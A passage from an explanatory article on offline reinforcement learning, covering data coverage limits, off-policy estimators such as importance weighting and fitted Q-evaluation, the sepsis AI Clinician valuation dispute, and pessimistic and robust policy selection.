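where |S| is the number of states and C* is the best policy's largest occupancy ratio. A method that penalises poorly covered actions achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that if C* is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy. That is a worst-case statement, and an algorithm may still find improvements among the decisions that the log covers.

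Good coverage is hard to arrange in advance. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) considers a firm that must fix its behaviour policy before collecting any data. Even with the best policy, the number of runs needed can grow like |A|^min(|S|−1, H), where |A| is the number of actions, |S| is the number of states and H is the length of a run. If only one sequence of 20 two-way choices leads to the reward, for example, a policy that chooses at random will find it about once in a million runs. A firm that can adjust its policy while collecting data needs far fewer runs.

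With very many states, the analyst has to assume something about the form of the value function. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that a correct assumption and varied data are not enough, although they are in ordinary regression. In their problem, every policy's value is exactly linear in m known features, and the log covers all the features as evenly as possible. Estimating a policy's value can still require on the order of (m/2)ᴴ records.

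Each step in the construction has a special state that never appears in the log. Its features combine those of the ordinary states, scaled so that its value is √(m/2) times theirs. An ordinary state can lead to the next step's special state, so its value includes that larger value, which is then multiplied again in the special state of its own step. Over H steps, this multiplication turns an average final reward of (m/2)^(−H/2) into a starting value of 1. If the average final reward is zero, the starting value is zero too. Only the final rewards in the log differ between these two cases, and they are +1 or −1 with almost equal probability. With eight features (m = 8) and ten steps, the average final reward is 1/1,024, and detecting it takes about a million records. With 20 steps, it takes about a trillion.

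In that construction, the log covers every feature but not every state that the policy visits, so the occupancy ratio is infinite. Bounding the ratio doesn't solve the problem in general. Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, construct problems in which no policy's ratio exceeds 16 and the analyst knows that the true value function is one of two candidates. The number of records needed still grows like |S|^(1/3), where |S| is the number of states. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, explains that such a log can contain misleading records from states that no policy could reach, such as a cleaning robot's data from times when someone had placed it on a shelf.

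Using only complete runs of a real behaviour policy excludes such records, but even this may not be enough if the analyst's assumption concerns only the target policy's value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia et al., 2024) shows that ordinary occupancy ratios then can't guarantee efficient evaluation. In its construction, the largest ratio grows only like H³, but the number of records needed grows like 2ᴴ. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) extends this construction from evaluating a policy to finding a good one.

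Stronger assumptions remove the exponential growth. One is Bellman completeness, which means that applying the Bellman equation to any function the model can represent gives another function it can represent. With Bellman completeness and adequate coverage, errors in the fitted values don't multiply at each step, and a polynomial number of records is enough. Che also lists a positive result for complete runs when every policy's value is linear in the features and the log covers all policies.

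These lower bounds come from problems built to be hard, so they don't show that a typical neural-network estimate will fail. Success on standard benchmarks is limited evidence that such estimates are reliable. Xiao and colleagues observe that the promising results almost always use logs from a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which cover the actions a good policy would take. They consider this way of collecting logs unrealistic.

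## Do estimators that need no model avoid the problem?

Estimators that need no model avoid errors in P̂, but they use the same finite log, so its sampling error still affects their estimates. Importance weighting can be unbiased, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Fitted Q-evaluation and weighting by occupancy are usually less noisy, but when the analyst can list all states and actions in a table, both give exactly the model-based estimate. *A review of off-policy evaluation in reinforcement learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2025) surveys the statistical theory of these methods.

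### Importance weighting

The probability of a logged run is the probability of its starting state times an action probability and a transition probability for every step. The target and behaviour policies act in the same environment. Dividing the run's probability under the target policy by its probability under the behaviour policy therefore cancels everything except the action probabilities, and leaves the run's weight:

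w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π_b is the behaviour policy. If run i has weight wᵢ and discounted return Gᵢ, the estimate from n runs is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ

The formula contains no transition probabilities, and the number of states doesn't matter. The estimate is unbiased if the analyst knows π_b, if π_b gives a nonzero probability to every action the target policy might take, and if nobody used these runs to design the target policy. A randomised experiment with held-out records meets all three conditions, which is why Bastani and colleagues prefer this method when its estimates are precise enough.

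Importance sampling needs no model, but its estimates are often unreliable when runs are long. Suppose the target policy is deterministic and the behaviour policy picks the same action half the time at each step. A run then matches the target policy for 20 steps with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A matching run gets a weight of 1,048,576, and every other run gets zero. Even if every run returns 1, so that the true value is 1, a log of a million runs gives an estimate of 0 about 39 per cent of the time, because no run matches. The estimate is 1.05 with one match and 2.10 with two.

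One common refinement, per-step weighting, multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't affect it. This reduces the noise when rewards arrive throughout the run, but not when the only reward comes at the end, as with a patient's survival. Another common refinement, self-normalised weighting, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In the 20-step example, it gives exactly 1 whenever at least one run matches. The estimate always stays within the range of the observed returns, but it is biased in small samples, and if only one run matches, the estimate is just that run's return.

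The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

If k runs have equal weights and the rest have zero, the effective sample size is k. In the example, a log of a million runs has an effective sample size of around one. A high value is less informative than a low one, because the runs that would have had very large weights may be missing from the log.

An action that the behaviour policy never takes causes a different error. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a website that always showed the same one of six possible rankings. The new policy would show that ranking 10 per cent of the time, so every record gets a weight of 0.1. Plain importance weighting then counts the other 90 per cent of the new policy's choices as earning nothing, and more data won't correct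 this. Tanaka and colleagues instead weight by the probability that a user clicks on each item, which can be positive for all items even under a fixed ranking. This works if the value of a click doesn't depend on what else was on the page, and it usually requires a model of clicks.

When the analyst has to estimate π_b, weighting and modelling can give the same result. *JUBILEE* (2026), a benchmark for debt-collection policies, notes that the two estimates are algebraically identical for one-step decisions when both use a table of contexts and actions. The estimated probability of action a in state s is N(s, a)/N(s), where N(s) is the number of records in s and N(s, a) is the number of those with action a. Each matching record therefore has weight π(a | s)N(s)/N(s, a). Summing the weighted rewards cancels N(s, a) and leaves π(a | s)N(s)r̂(s, a), where r̂(s, a) is the mean reward in the matching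 records. This is also the model's contribution for that pair.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards. It starts from a guess, often zero, and repeatedly regresses a target value on the state and action:

Q̂ₖ₊₁ = the function q that minimises Σ [ r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) Q̂ₖ(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]²

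The outer sum runs over the log's records. Q̂ predicts one reward after the first pass, two after the second, and so on.

With a table, q can take a separate value for every pair, and the value that minimises squared error is the average of the targets for that pair. The average reward is r̂(s, a), and the share of records that lead to s′ is P̂(s′ | s, a). The regression therefore computes

Q̂ₖ₊₁(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) V̂ₖ(s′)

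where V̂ₖ(s′) averages Q̂ₖ(s′, a′) over the target policy's actions. This is the Bellman equation of the estimated model. For the catalogue firm's policy of mailing everyone, the first pass gives $4.80 for an active customer and −$0.70 for a lapsed one. The second gives $8.13 and $0.16, and after 75 passes both figures are within a cent of the model's $30 and $20. The analyst never wrote down P̂, but its errors are all in the answer. Choosing a policy by these values therefore brings the same optimism as choosing it in the model.

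When there are too many states for a table, the analyst fits a neural network or another flexible function, and the two methods can differ. Regression errors still matter most in the states that the target policy visits, and good coverage and Bellman completeness keep these errors from growing exponentially with the horizon. Uehara and colleagues point out that a richer set of functions doesn't necessarily make completeness more plausible, because applying the Bellman equation to each added function must also produce a function in the set.

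### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimate starts with a model's prediction and uses importance weighting only to correct it. For a one-step decision, each record contributes

V̂(s) + [ π(a | s) / π̂_b(a | s) ] [ r − r̂(s, a) ]

If separate records supplied r̂ and π̂_b, the expected error in state s is

Σₐ π(a | s) [ 1 − π_b(a | s)/π̂_b(a | s) ] [ r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) ]

The bias is a product of two errors, so it is zero if either the action probabilities or the predicted rewards are right. Suppose the model overstates the reward of the target policy's action by $10. With the correct action probability, the correction removes the whole $10 on average. If the analyst estimates the probability as 0.25 when it is really 0.20, $2 of the error remains. But if the analyst estimates it as 0.10 when it is really 0.30, the correction overshoots and leaves the estimate $20 too low, a larger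 error than the original $10.

Jiang and Li extended the method to sequences by applying the correction at every step, working backwards from the end of the run:

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [ rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here ρₜ is the ratio of action probabilities at step t, D is zero after the last step, and the estimate is the average of D₀ over the runs. Setting Q̂ to zero everywhere gives per-step importance weighting.

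In their variance formula, Q̂ appears only in the term for the behaviour policy's random choice of action. A perfect Q̂ eliminates that term but leaves the variance from random rewards and next states, multiplied by the squared weights. The 20-step example shows how large this remaining variance can be, assuming no discounting, noise of standard deviation σ in each reward, and states that don't depend on earlier actions. With a million runs and a perfect Q̂, the doubly robust estimate has a standard error of about 1.4σ. The count-based model's standard error is about 0.006σ, because it pools all the records of an action at each step, including those from runs that departed from the target policy earlier. The doubly robust estimate doesn't use the Markov assumption, and without that assumption no unbiased estimate can have lower variance than the doubly robust estimate with a perfect Q̂.

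In Jiang and Li's tests, the doubly robust estimate was more accurate than importance weighting when the task was driving a car up a hill. On a sailing task, self-normalised weighting was as accurate as the doubly robust estimate for two of the four target policies. The third test simulated 22-step email exchanges with charity donors and used a version of the doubly robust estimate that assumes the model's transition probabilities are correct. This version adds some bias but removes much of the noise, and it was the most accurate method for every target policy. The model's transitions were almost perfect in that test, so the result shows how much an accurate model helps but not how often one is available.

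### Weighting by occupancy

The product of ratios is what makes the weights explode. Occupancy weighting replaces it with a single occupancy ratio for each record, μ(s, a) = d(s, a)/b(s, a). The estimate from n records is

V̂ = [1/(1 − γ)] (1/n) Σᵢ μ̂(sᵢ, aᵢ) rᵢ

Even an analyst who knows the behaviour policy exactly must still estimate μ, because d depends on the unknown transitions. The estimate uses the fact that a policy's visits to any state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. For any function f, this gives

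average over the log of μ(s, a) [ f(s, a) − γ f(s′, π) ] = (1 − γ) f(s₀, π)

where s₀ is the starting state and f(s, π) is the average of f(s, a) over the target policy's actions. The equation holds exactly in an unlimited log. The analyst looks for a ratio that satisfies it for many choices of f. It doesn't involve π_b, so this method can work when nobody recorded the action probabilities.

In the catalogue example, the equations reproduce the earlier ratios, 2.69 for mailing active customers and 1.31 for mailing lapsed ones. Each of these state-action pairs makes up a quarter of the log, so the estimate is again 10 × (0.25 × 2.69 × $4.80 − 0.25 × 1.31 × $0.70) = $30. If the true return rate is 0.2 instead of 0.3, the correct ratios are 2.43 and 1.57, and the estimate is too high by the same $3.52 as before, because the log's three lucky returns make customers seem active more of the time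 than they would be.

Combining μ̂ with Q̂ gives a doubly robust estimate without the long product:

V̂ = Q̂(s₀, π) + [1/(1 − γ)] (1/n) Σᵢ μ̂(sᵢ, aᵢ) [ rᵢ + γQ̂(s′ᵢ, π) − Q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]

When μ̂ and Q̂ are fitted on records separate from those used for the estimate, the estimator's bias is the average product of the error in μ̂ and the one-step error in Q̂. According to Uehara and colleagues, the estimator reaches the lowest possible large-sample variance if both errors shrink faster than n^(-1/4), where n is the sample size, a much weaker requirement than the usual n^(-1/2). If the environment stays the same over time, the estimate can converge on the true value from one very long run, whereas weighting whole runs requires many runs.

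| Method | What it relies on | Main source of error | Effect of a longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated model | Markov state, accurate transitions and rewards | Errors in P̂ and r̂ | Polynomial growth with good coverage |
| Importance weighting | Known action probabilities | A few runs with huge weights | Usually exponential growth |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Markov state, functions that satisfy completeness | Regression error where the log is thin | Polynomial growth if the assumptions hold |
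| Doubly robust, run weights | Accurate action probabilities or accurate Q̂ | Outcome noise multiplied by the weights | Usually exponential growth |
| Occupancy weighting | Markov state, a well-estimated ratio | Error in μ̂ | Polynomial growth if the ratio is bounded |

### What benchmarks have found

No estimator is best in every setting, and results depend heavily on the log. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compared estimators on a set of discount policies whose true values spanned 0.34 reward units. One log came from a single policy that randomised over all the actions, so every action had support. On that log, fitted Q-evaluation still ranked the policies no better than chance, with a rank correlation of −0.04. The best policy spent 75 per cent of its time in states that almost never appeared in the log, and fitted Q-evaluation undervalued it by 0.23.

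Importance weighting and doubly robust estimation failed on the same log because its 500 runs had an effective sample size of only about 1.5. Every method did better on a log that mixed several past policies. Fitted Q-evaluation's error for the best policy shrank to 0.03, and the effective sample size rose to about 57 for the four candidates that resembled a policy in the mixture.

Importance weighting can do reasonably well when the target and behaviour policies are close. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) used a sepsis simulator with known true policy values and drew 50 logs of 1,000 patients each from a nearly optimal behaviour policy. Per-step weighting had an average effective sample size of 77, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the true values.

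Doubly robust estimates have performed well for one-step decisions, which don't require multiplying weights over many steps. *Beyond IPS* compared six estimators on simulated advertising and on traffic from a large production system. The logs lacked the action probabilities, so the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the policies' choices and derived the weights from it. The doubly robust estimator picked the best candidate most often in production, and also in simulation when the policies had low or medium overlap.

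### Choosing an estimator without the true value

Benchmark designers can tell which estimator was closest because they know the true values. An analyst with only a log doesn't know them, and held-out records are not a simple substitute. The squared one-step error of a fitted Q̂ on new records, the average of [Q̂(s, a) − r − γQ̂(s′, π)]², is an obvious but misleading test. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) explain in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* that this score includes the variance of the next state's estimated value as well as the real error in Q̂, so it favours candidates that give all states similar values.

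Suppose the catalogue firm's estimated transition probabilities are the true ones, each mailing earns exactly its average reward, and the held-out records contain equal numbers of active and lapsed customers. The correct values, $30 for active customers and $20 for lapsed ones, score 14.99 because customers move at random between two states with different values. A candidate that values every customer at $20.50 scores 7.56. Since lower scores are better, the test ranks this candidate above the correct values, even though it undervalues active customers by $9.50.

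Van der Laan and colleagues instead compare candidates in pairs. For each candidate, they multiply its one-step errors by the difference between its values and a rival's, then average over the held-out records. If the candidate is correct, its errors average zero in every state, so the result is zero for any rival. In the example, the correct values score 0 and the flat candidate scores 13.75 when compared with them. The full method subtracts a penalty so that a good candidate isn't ruled out by comparison with a very bad one, then picks the candidate with the lowest worst-case score.

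They tested the method on a simulated hopping robot, with 15 candidates in each problem. They also tested it on DeepOPE, a set of 220 problems from four simulated robots, with 60 versions of fitted Q-evaluation as the candidates in each. The table gives the average error in the selected candidate's estimate of the policy's value. The hopping-robot errors are in units of return, and the DeepOPE errors are fractions of the gap between the best and worst policies.

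| Selection rule | Hopper, main tests | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise validation | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| Earlier pairwise method | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared one-step error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

Pairwise methods were clearly better than the squared error, but on DeepOPE even the best rule left an average error of 59 per cent of the range. Some of that error may come from problems where none of the 60 candidates was accurate, which no selection rule can fix. The method's guarantee is also relative to the best candidate. Its simplest form requires a condition that can fail when the target policy visits states different from those in the log. A weighted form avoids that condition but needs an estimate of the occupancy ratio, which the analyst must also select. Before selecting one, the researchers discarded ratios with an effective sample size below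 5 per cent.

Estimated models are easier to tune than fitted Q-evaluation. Uehara and colleagues note that an analyst can tune a model by ordinary cross-validation, because predicting the next state and reward is a standard supervised problem, and that fitted Q-evaluation has no natural equivalent. But a model that predicts single steps well can still give inaccurate policy values, so cross-validation doesn't settle which estimate to believe.

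### The sepsis case

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors disagree about how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) each patient needs. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy learned from intensive-care records that recommends doses of both every four hours. They presented it as a demonstration that reinforcement learning could produce useful recommendations. They estimated the policy's value using self-normalised importance weighting.

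In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) showed how fragile such valuations are. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were among the co-authors. The team used records of 19,275 patients, sorted their conditions into 750 states and allowed 25 combinations of doses. For each of 50 random splits, they learned a policy from 80 per cent of the patients and estimated its value on the other 3,855.

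On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients had received the recommended treatment at every step. These patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment in each state matched only 167 patients at every step. No deterministic policy could have matched the doctors more closely, so the shortage of matching patients was mainly due to long treatment sequences and variation in doctors' choices, and a better learning algorithm wouldn't have solved it.

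The estimates were incompatible. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, discounted by 0.95 per interval, and on this scale the doctors' policy was worth about 30. Unweighted importance estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. Under the estimated model, the learned policy was worth up to 70, although a value of about 50 would already mean that nobody died. A self-normalised doubly robust estimate was higher for the learned policy than for the doctors', but it used the same optimistic model. Self-normalised per-step weighting, which used no model, showed no clear advantage for the learned policy.

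That last method also ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. Only patients who received neither treatment count towards this estimate, and they were mostly the least ill. A very sick patient whom doctors left untreated would get a very large weight, to represent all the similar patients who were treated. If the log contains no such patient, self-normalisation gives that weight to healthier patients. Differences in severity that the 750 states don't capture would add to the bias.

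The recommendations depended on arbitrary choices. When the team sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26 per cent of treatments. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14 per cent. The team also examined a popular informal check that plots mortality against the gap between the actual and recommended doses. Mortality was lowest where the two doses agreed, but this is weak evidence for the policy because the plots looked much the same for random treatment and for no treatment. They looked similar because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often.

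In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues answered a separate critique by Russell Jeter and colleagues. They stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, tested only on past records and nowhere near ready to treat patients. They also objected that Jeter's team had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so its results couldn't show whether the original findings were reproducible. This objection to the attempted replication is fair, but it doesn't address the small effective sample.

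The developers' other replies are weaker evidence for the policy's value. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time. That makes each recommendation less unusual, but importance weighting requires a match at every step. Even if doctors agreed with the policy half the time, only one patient in 8,192 would match for 13 steps. The developers also simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent in the data. A count-based model that follows the doctors' policy reproduces the averages of the data it was built from almost automatically, so this check is weak evidence about a different policy.

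Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the method had selected the healthiest patients in the no-treatment result. They argued that the AI Clinician didn't benefit in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave and so wasn't simply recommending no treatment. This rules out the simplest form of this bias, but the patients whose treatment happened to match the policy could still have been unrepresentative. They acknowledged that their estimate and its confidence interval might both be biased.

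Later papers differed on whether to report such estimates. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) reported that a successor policy beat both the doctors and the original policy under three estimators. The paper capped each patient's weight at ten billion, which still lets one patient outweigh all the others. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) declined to report any such estimate for its sepsis policy, partly because withholding treatment could score so well.

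Reporting several estimators together is still common in medicine. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses four to "triangulate" a policy's value: a model, fitted Q-evaluation, self-normalised weighting and a doubly robust estimate. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they share the same patients and the doubly robust estimate is built on the fitted Q-values. Disagreement is more informative. In a stroke registry, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) found an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients and a largest weight of 9.8 × 10¹⁴. With weights capped at 10, the doubly robust and fitted-Q estimates differed by 0.055, above the study's limit of 0.02. The difference fell to 0.007 after the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding.

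*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) restricts its target policies to treatments that overlap with what doctors gave. It fits the Q-functions for evaluation separately from the one that selects treatments, and computes the doubly robust estimate both with and without a cap on the weights. Capping pulls the estimate towards the fitted Q-values, so comparing the two results shows how much the estimate depends on the cap.

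## Should a policy be chosen by a lower bound on its value?

Choosing a policy by a lower bound on its value makes sense for a firm or hospital that mainly wants to avoid a policy that performs much worse than estimated. If the aim is the highest value on average, combining each estimate with prior knowledge is better in principle. The two approaches often lead to the same choice, because both reduce estimates based on few records.

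### Three rules, one example

Suppose policy A has an estimated value of 10 with a standard error of 0.2, and policy B has an estimated value of 12 with a standard error of 3. The errors are normal and independent.

| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 10 | 12 | B |
| Highest one-sided 95% lower bound | 9.67 | 7.07 | A |
| Highest estimate after shrinkage | 9.96 | 9.30 | A |

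Choosing the policy with the highest estimate maximises expected value if the analyst had no reason, before seeing the log, to think one value more likely than another. Under that assumption, B has a 75 per cent chance of being the better policy, and its value is on average 2 higher than A's.

The lower bound is the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors. Choosing by it maximises the value that the analyst can promise with 95 per cent confidence, but ignores how good the policy might turn out to be. At any confidence level below about 76 per cent, B would have the higher bound. The right level depends on how much harm a shortfall would do, which the analyst can't determine from the log. An analyst who compares many policies also needs all the bounds to hold at once. With 20 candidates, subtracting 2.81 standard errors from each estimate is enough for 95 per cent confidence overall.

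Shrinkage is the earlier remedy of pulling noisy estimates towards a prior value. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation τ, an estimate V̂ with standard error σ becomes

m + (V̂ − m) τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The table uses a prior with mean 9 and standard deviation 1. Shrinkage leaves A's estimate with 96 per cent of its original distance from 9 and B's with only 10 per cent, and B's chance of being the better policy falls to 25 per cent. Choosing the highest shrunken estimate maximises expected value given the prior. If the prior is right, this also removes the optimizer's curse. The shrunken estimate is the policy's average true value over all the cases that could have produced this log, and using the log to choose a policy doesn't change that average.

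But B would rank first again if the prior standard deviation were above about 2.1. A firm can estimate the prior if it has measured the values of many earlier policies, but it has to guess when it tries its first policy of a new kind.

### Penalising rarely tried actions

A Markov decision process usually has far too many policies to compute a bound for each. Pessimism, in the technical sense, builds the caution into the Bellman equation instead. With known rewards between 0 and 1, the analyst solves

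V̂(s) = maxₐ max{ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′) − u(s, a), 0 }

where u(s, a) is a penalty that shrinks as N(s, a) grows. The penalty must be large enough to cover the error in the estimated value of the next state, with high probability, for every pair at once. The objective is then the highest penalised value.

Chen and colleagues describe two ways to set the penalty. The simpler one uses only the range of possible values and is proportional to 1/((1 − γ)√N(s, a)). The other also uses the estimated variance of the next state's value. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

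u(s, a) ≈ √( Var[V̂(s′)] / N(s, a) ) + 1 / ((1 − γ)N(s, a))

If a state-action pair never appears in the log, the penalty is at least the whole range of values, 1/(1 − γ), and the pair's penalised value is zero.

The second term of the formula matters when a log happens to show no variation. In the survival chain, the log of fifty renewals gave an estimate of $100 with a standard error of zero. The variance term of the penalty is also zero, but the second term is 100/50, or $2 a month. This is more than the dollar the subscriber pays, so the penalised value is zero.

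This is safe but extremely cautious. An exact 95 per cent lower limit on the renewal probability would give a value of $14.80, which is still above the true $9.17 because this log is one of the few so favourable that a 95 per cent bound fails.

### Why only a good policy needs good coverage

The main argument for pessimism is that its loss depends on how well the log covers one good policy, and not on how well it covers every policy. The proof for one-step decisions takes three inequalities. Suppose every estimate is within u(a) of the true value V(a), and let â be the action with the highest lower bound, V̂(a) − u(a). Then for any other action a,

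V(â) ≥ V̂(â) − u(â) ≥ V̂(a) − u(a) ≥ V(a) − 2u(a)

The outer steps hold because each error is within its margin, and the middle step holds because â has the highest lower bound. When a is the best action, this shows that the loss is at most twice its margin, however wide the margins for bad actions are.

Choosing the highest estimate has a weaker guarantee, because the loss is at most u(a) + u(â) and â may be the action with the widest margin. In the example with A and B, the 95 per cent margins are 0.33 and 4.94. If A is the better policy, the guaranteed maximum loss is 0.66 when choosing by lower bound and 5.26 when choosing the highest estimate.

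Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, attribute the difference to an asymmetry between underestimates and overestimates. Underestimates do little harm as long as at least one good policy has a fairly accurate estimate, but overestimating a single bad policy can cause a large loss. They expect this to happen often in practice, because most possible policies are bad and most have few relevant records, so some bad policies will look excellent by chance. The argument is plausible for typical problems, but they don't prove it.

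The two-action example from Chen and colleagues, in which the log contains the worse action only once, shows the benefit of choosing by a lower bound. Choosing the action with the higher average picks the worse one about 16 per cent of the time, however long the log is. To get the lower bound, they subtract from each average a penalty of √(2 ln(4k/δ)/N), where k is the number of actions, N is the number of times the action appears in the log, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 3.19 for the worse action and 0.10 for the better one. The analyst then chooses the worse action in only about one log in 45,000.

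For sequential decisions, the corresponding result comes from Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* They prove it for tasks of a fixed length. In discounted form it is

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 Σₛ,ₐ x*(s, a) u(s, a)

where π* is the best policy, π̂ is the chosen one, and x*(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that π* takes action a in state s. The proof has two parts. Because the penalties cover the one-step errors, the penalised value of the chosen policy can't exceed its true value. And in each state, the penalised equation undervalues the best policy's action by at most 2u(s, a), once for the possible error and once for the penalty itself. Adding up these shortfalls along the path of the best policy gives the sum. The same proof works if any other policy replaces π* in the comparison.

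Jin and colleagues don't require the log to cover all actions. The behaviour policy may have changed in response to earlier results, provided the log comes from the same process in which the new policy will act. They also show that, when transitions and rewards are linear in known features, no other method can have a much better worst-case guarantee. The gap between their guarantee and the best possible one depends only on the number of features and the horizon.

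The proven data requirement grows like 1/(1 − γ)⁵ with the simpler penalty and like 1/(1 − γ)³ with the variance-based one, a difference of a factor of 10,000 at γ = 0.99. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that the variance-based penalty achieves the better rate at every level of accuracy. Earlier methods needed a very large log before their guarantees matched that rate.

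Even at the better rate, the worst case can require a lot of data. With 64 states, a largest occupancy ratio of 2 for the best policy, and γ = 0.99, limiting the loss to 1 on a scale from 0 to 100 takes about 128 million records, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

Robust planning starts from a set of models that are consistent with the log. Writing 𝒫 for this set, the objective is

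max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P) ]

where V(π, P) is the value of π when the transition probabilities are P. The guarantee is simple. If 𝒫 contains the true model, the chosen policy is worth at least its worst-case value. This holds for all policies at once, so searching among them doesn't weaken it.

One way to build the set is to let each row of transition probabilities differ from P̂(· | s, a) by a total of at most ε(s, a), with ε shrinking like 1/√N(s, a). The worst row in the set moves up to ε/2 of probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. Robust planning therefore lowers the value of each action by at most γε/2 times the gap between the highest and lowest state values, which is in effect another way to penalize actions with little data.

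If the rows for different states can vary independently, the worst case obeys a Bellman equation and is easy to compute. But it can give a much lower value than the ordinary lower bound because it assumes the worst in every row at once. Suppose the firm in the two-state catalogue example mails everyone. With ten records per row, the one-sided 95 per cent lower limits are about 0.59 for the chance of keeping an active customer and 0.06 for the chance of bringing back a lapsed one. If both chances were at these limits, an active customer would be worth $9.36. The ordinary lower bound, $30 minus 1.645 standard errors, is about $15.50. It is higher because the errors are independent, so the probability of errors this unfavourable in both rows is only about one in 400.

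The gap widens with the number of states. In the simplified problem with 64 equally common states and independent reward errors of standard deviation σ, a 95 per cent lower bound on a fixed policy's value is 0.21σ per step below the estimate. Taking the 95 per cent lower bound separately in every state lowers the value by 1.645σ per step, eight times as much.

An analyst can reduce this excess by limiting the total disagreement between a model and the log. In *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues construct a set of models limited in this way, using large deviations theory, which describes how quickly the probability of a misleading log falls as the log grows. Their method estimates the long-run average reward and needs only one continuous run from an unknown behaviour policy. For any chosen rate at which the probability of overestimation must fall, they prove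 that their worst-case value is the least conservative estimate that achieves it. However, limiting total disagreement links the errors in different states, so an exact calculation is generally intractable for large problems. Their approximate method compared well with existing ones on standard test problems, although its theoretical running time grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

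### The percentile criterion

Erick Delage and Shie Mannor proposed a less extreme objective in 2010. The analyst starts from a probability distribution over models, such as the Dirichlet posterior, and looks for the policy and the highest number y that satisfy

Pr( V(π) ≥ y | log ) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, the criterion chooses the policy whose value has the highest 5th percentile, y. Given the prior, that policy's true value is at least y with 95 per cent probability. A distribution over models replaces the uncertainty set, and a smaller δ makes the choice more cautious. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that the criterion becomes robust planning when the confidence level, 1 − δ, reaches 100 per cent.

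The percentile criterion allows errors to cancel. If the transitions are known, the reward errors are independent and normal, and the prior adds no information, the percentile for a policy is

V̂(π) − z √( Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a)² σ(s, a)² / N(s, a) )

where z is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence, x(s, a) is the corresponding number of visits for π, and σ(s, a) is the standard deviation of a single reward there. Separate limits for every pair would instead subtract z Σ x(s, a)σ(s, a)/√N(s, a), which is larger whenever the policy uses more than one uncertain pair. But a percentile says nothing about how bad the worst 5 per cent of cases are. If the factory has a 4 per cent chance of ruin under some policy, the 5th percentile may not reflect it at all.

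Computation is a further difficulty. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, compare objectives that summarise a policy's value across possible models. When the true model is unknown but fixed, optimising either a percentile or the average over models is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The best policy may also need to depend on past transitions, because they give clues about which model is true.

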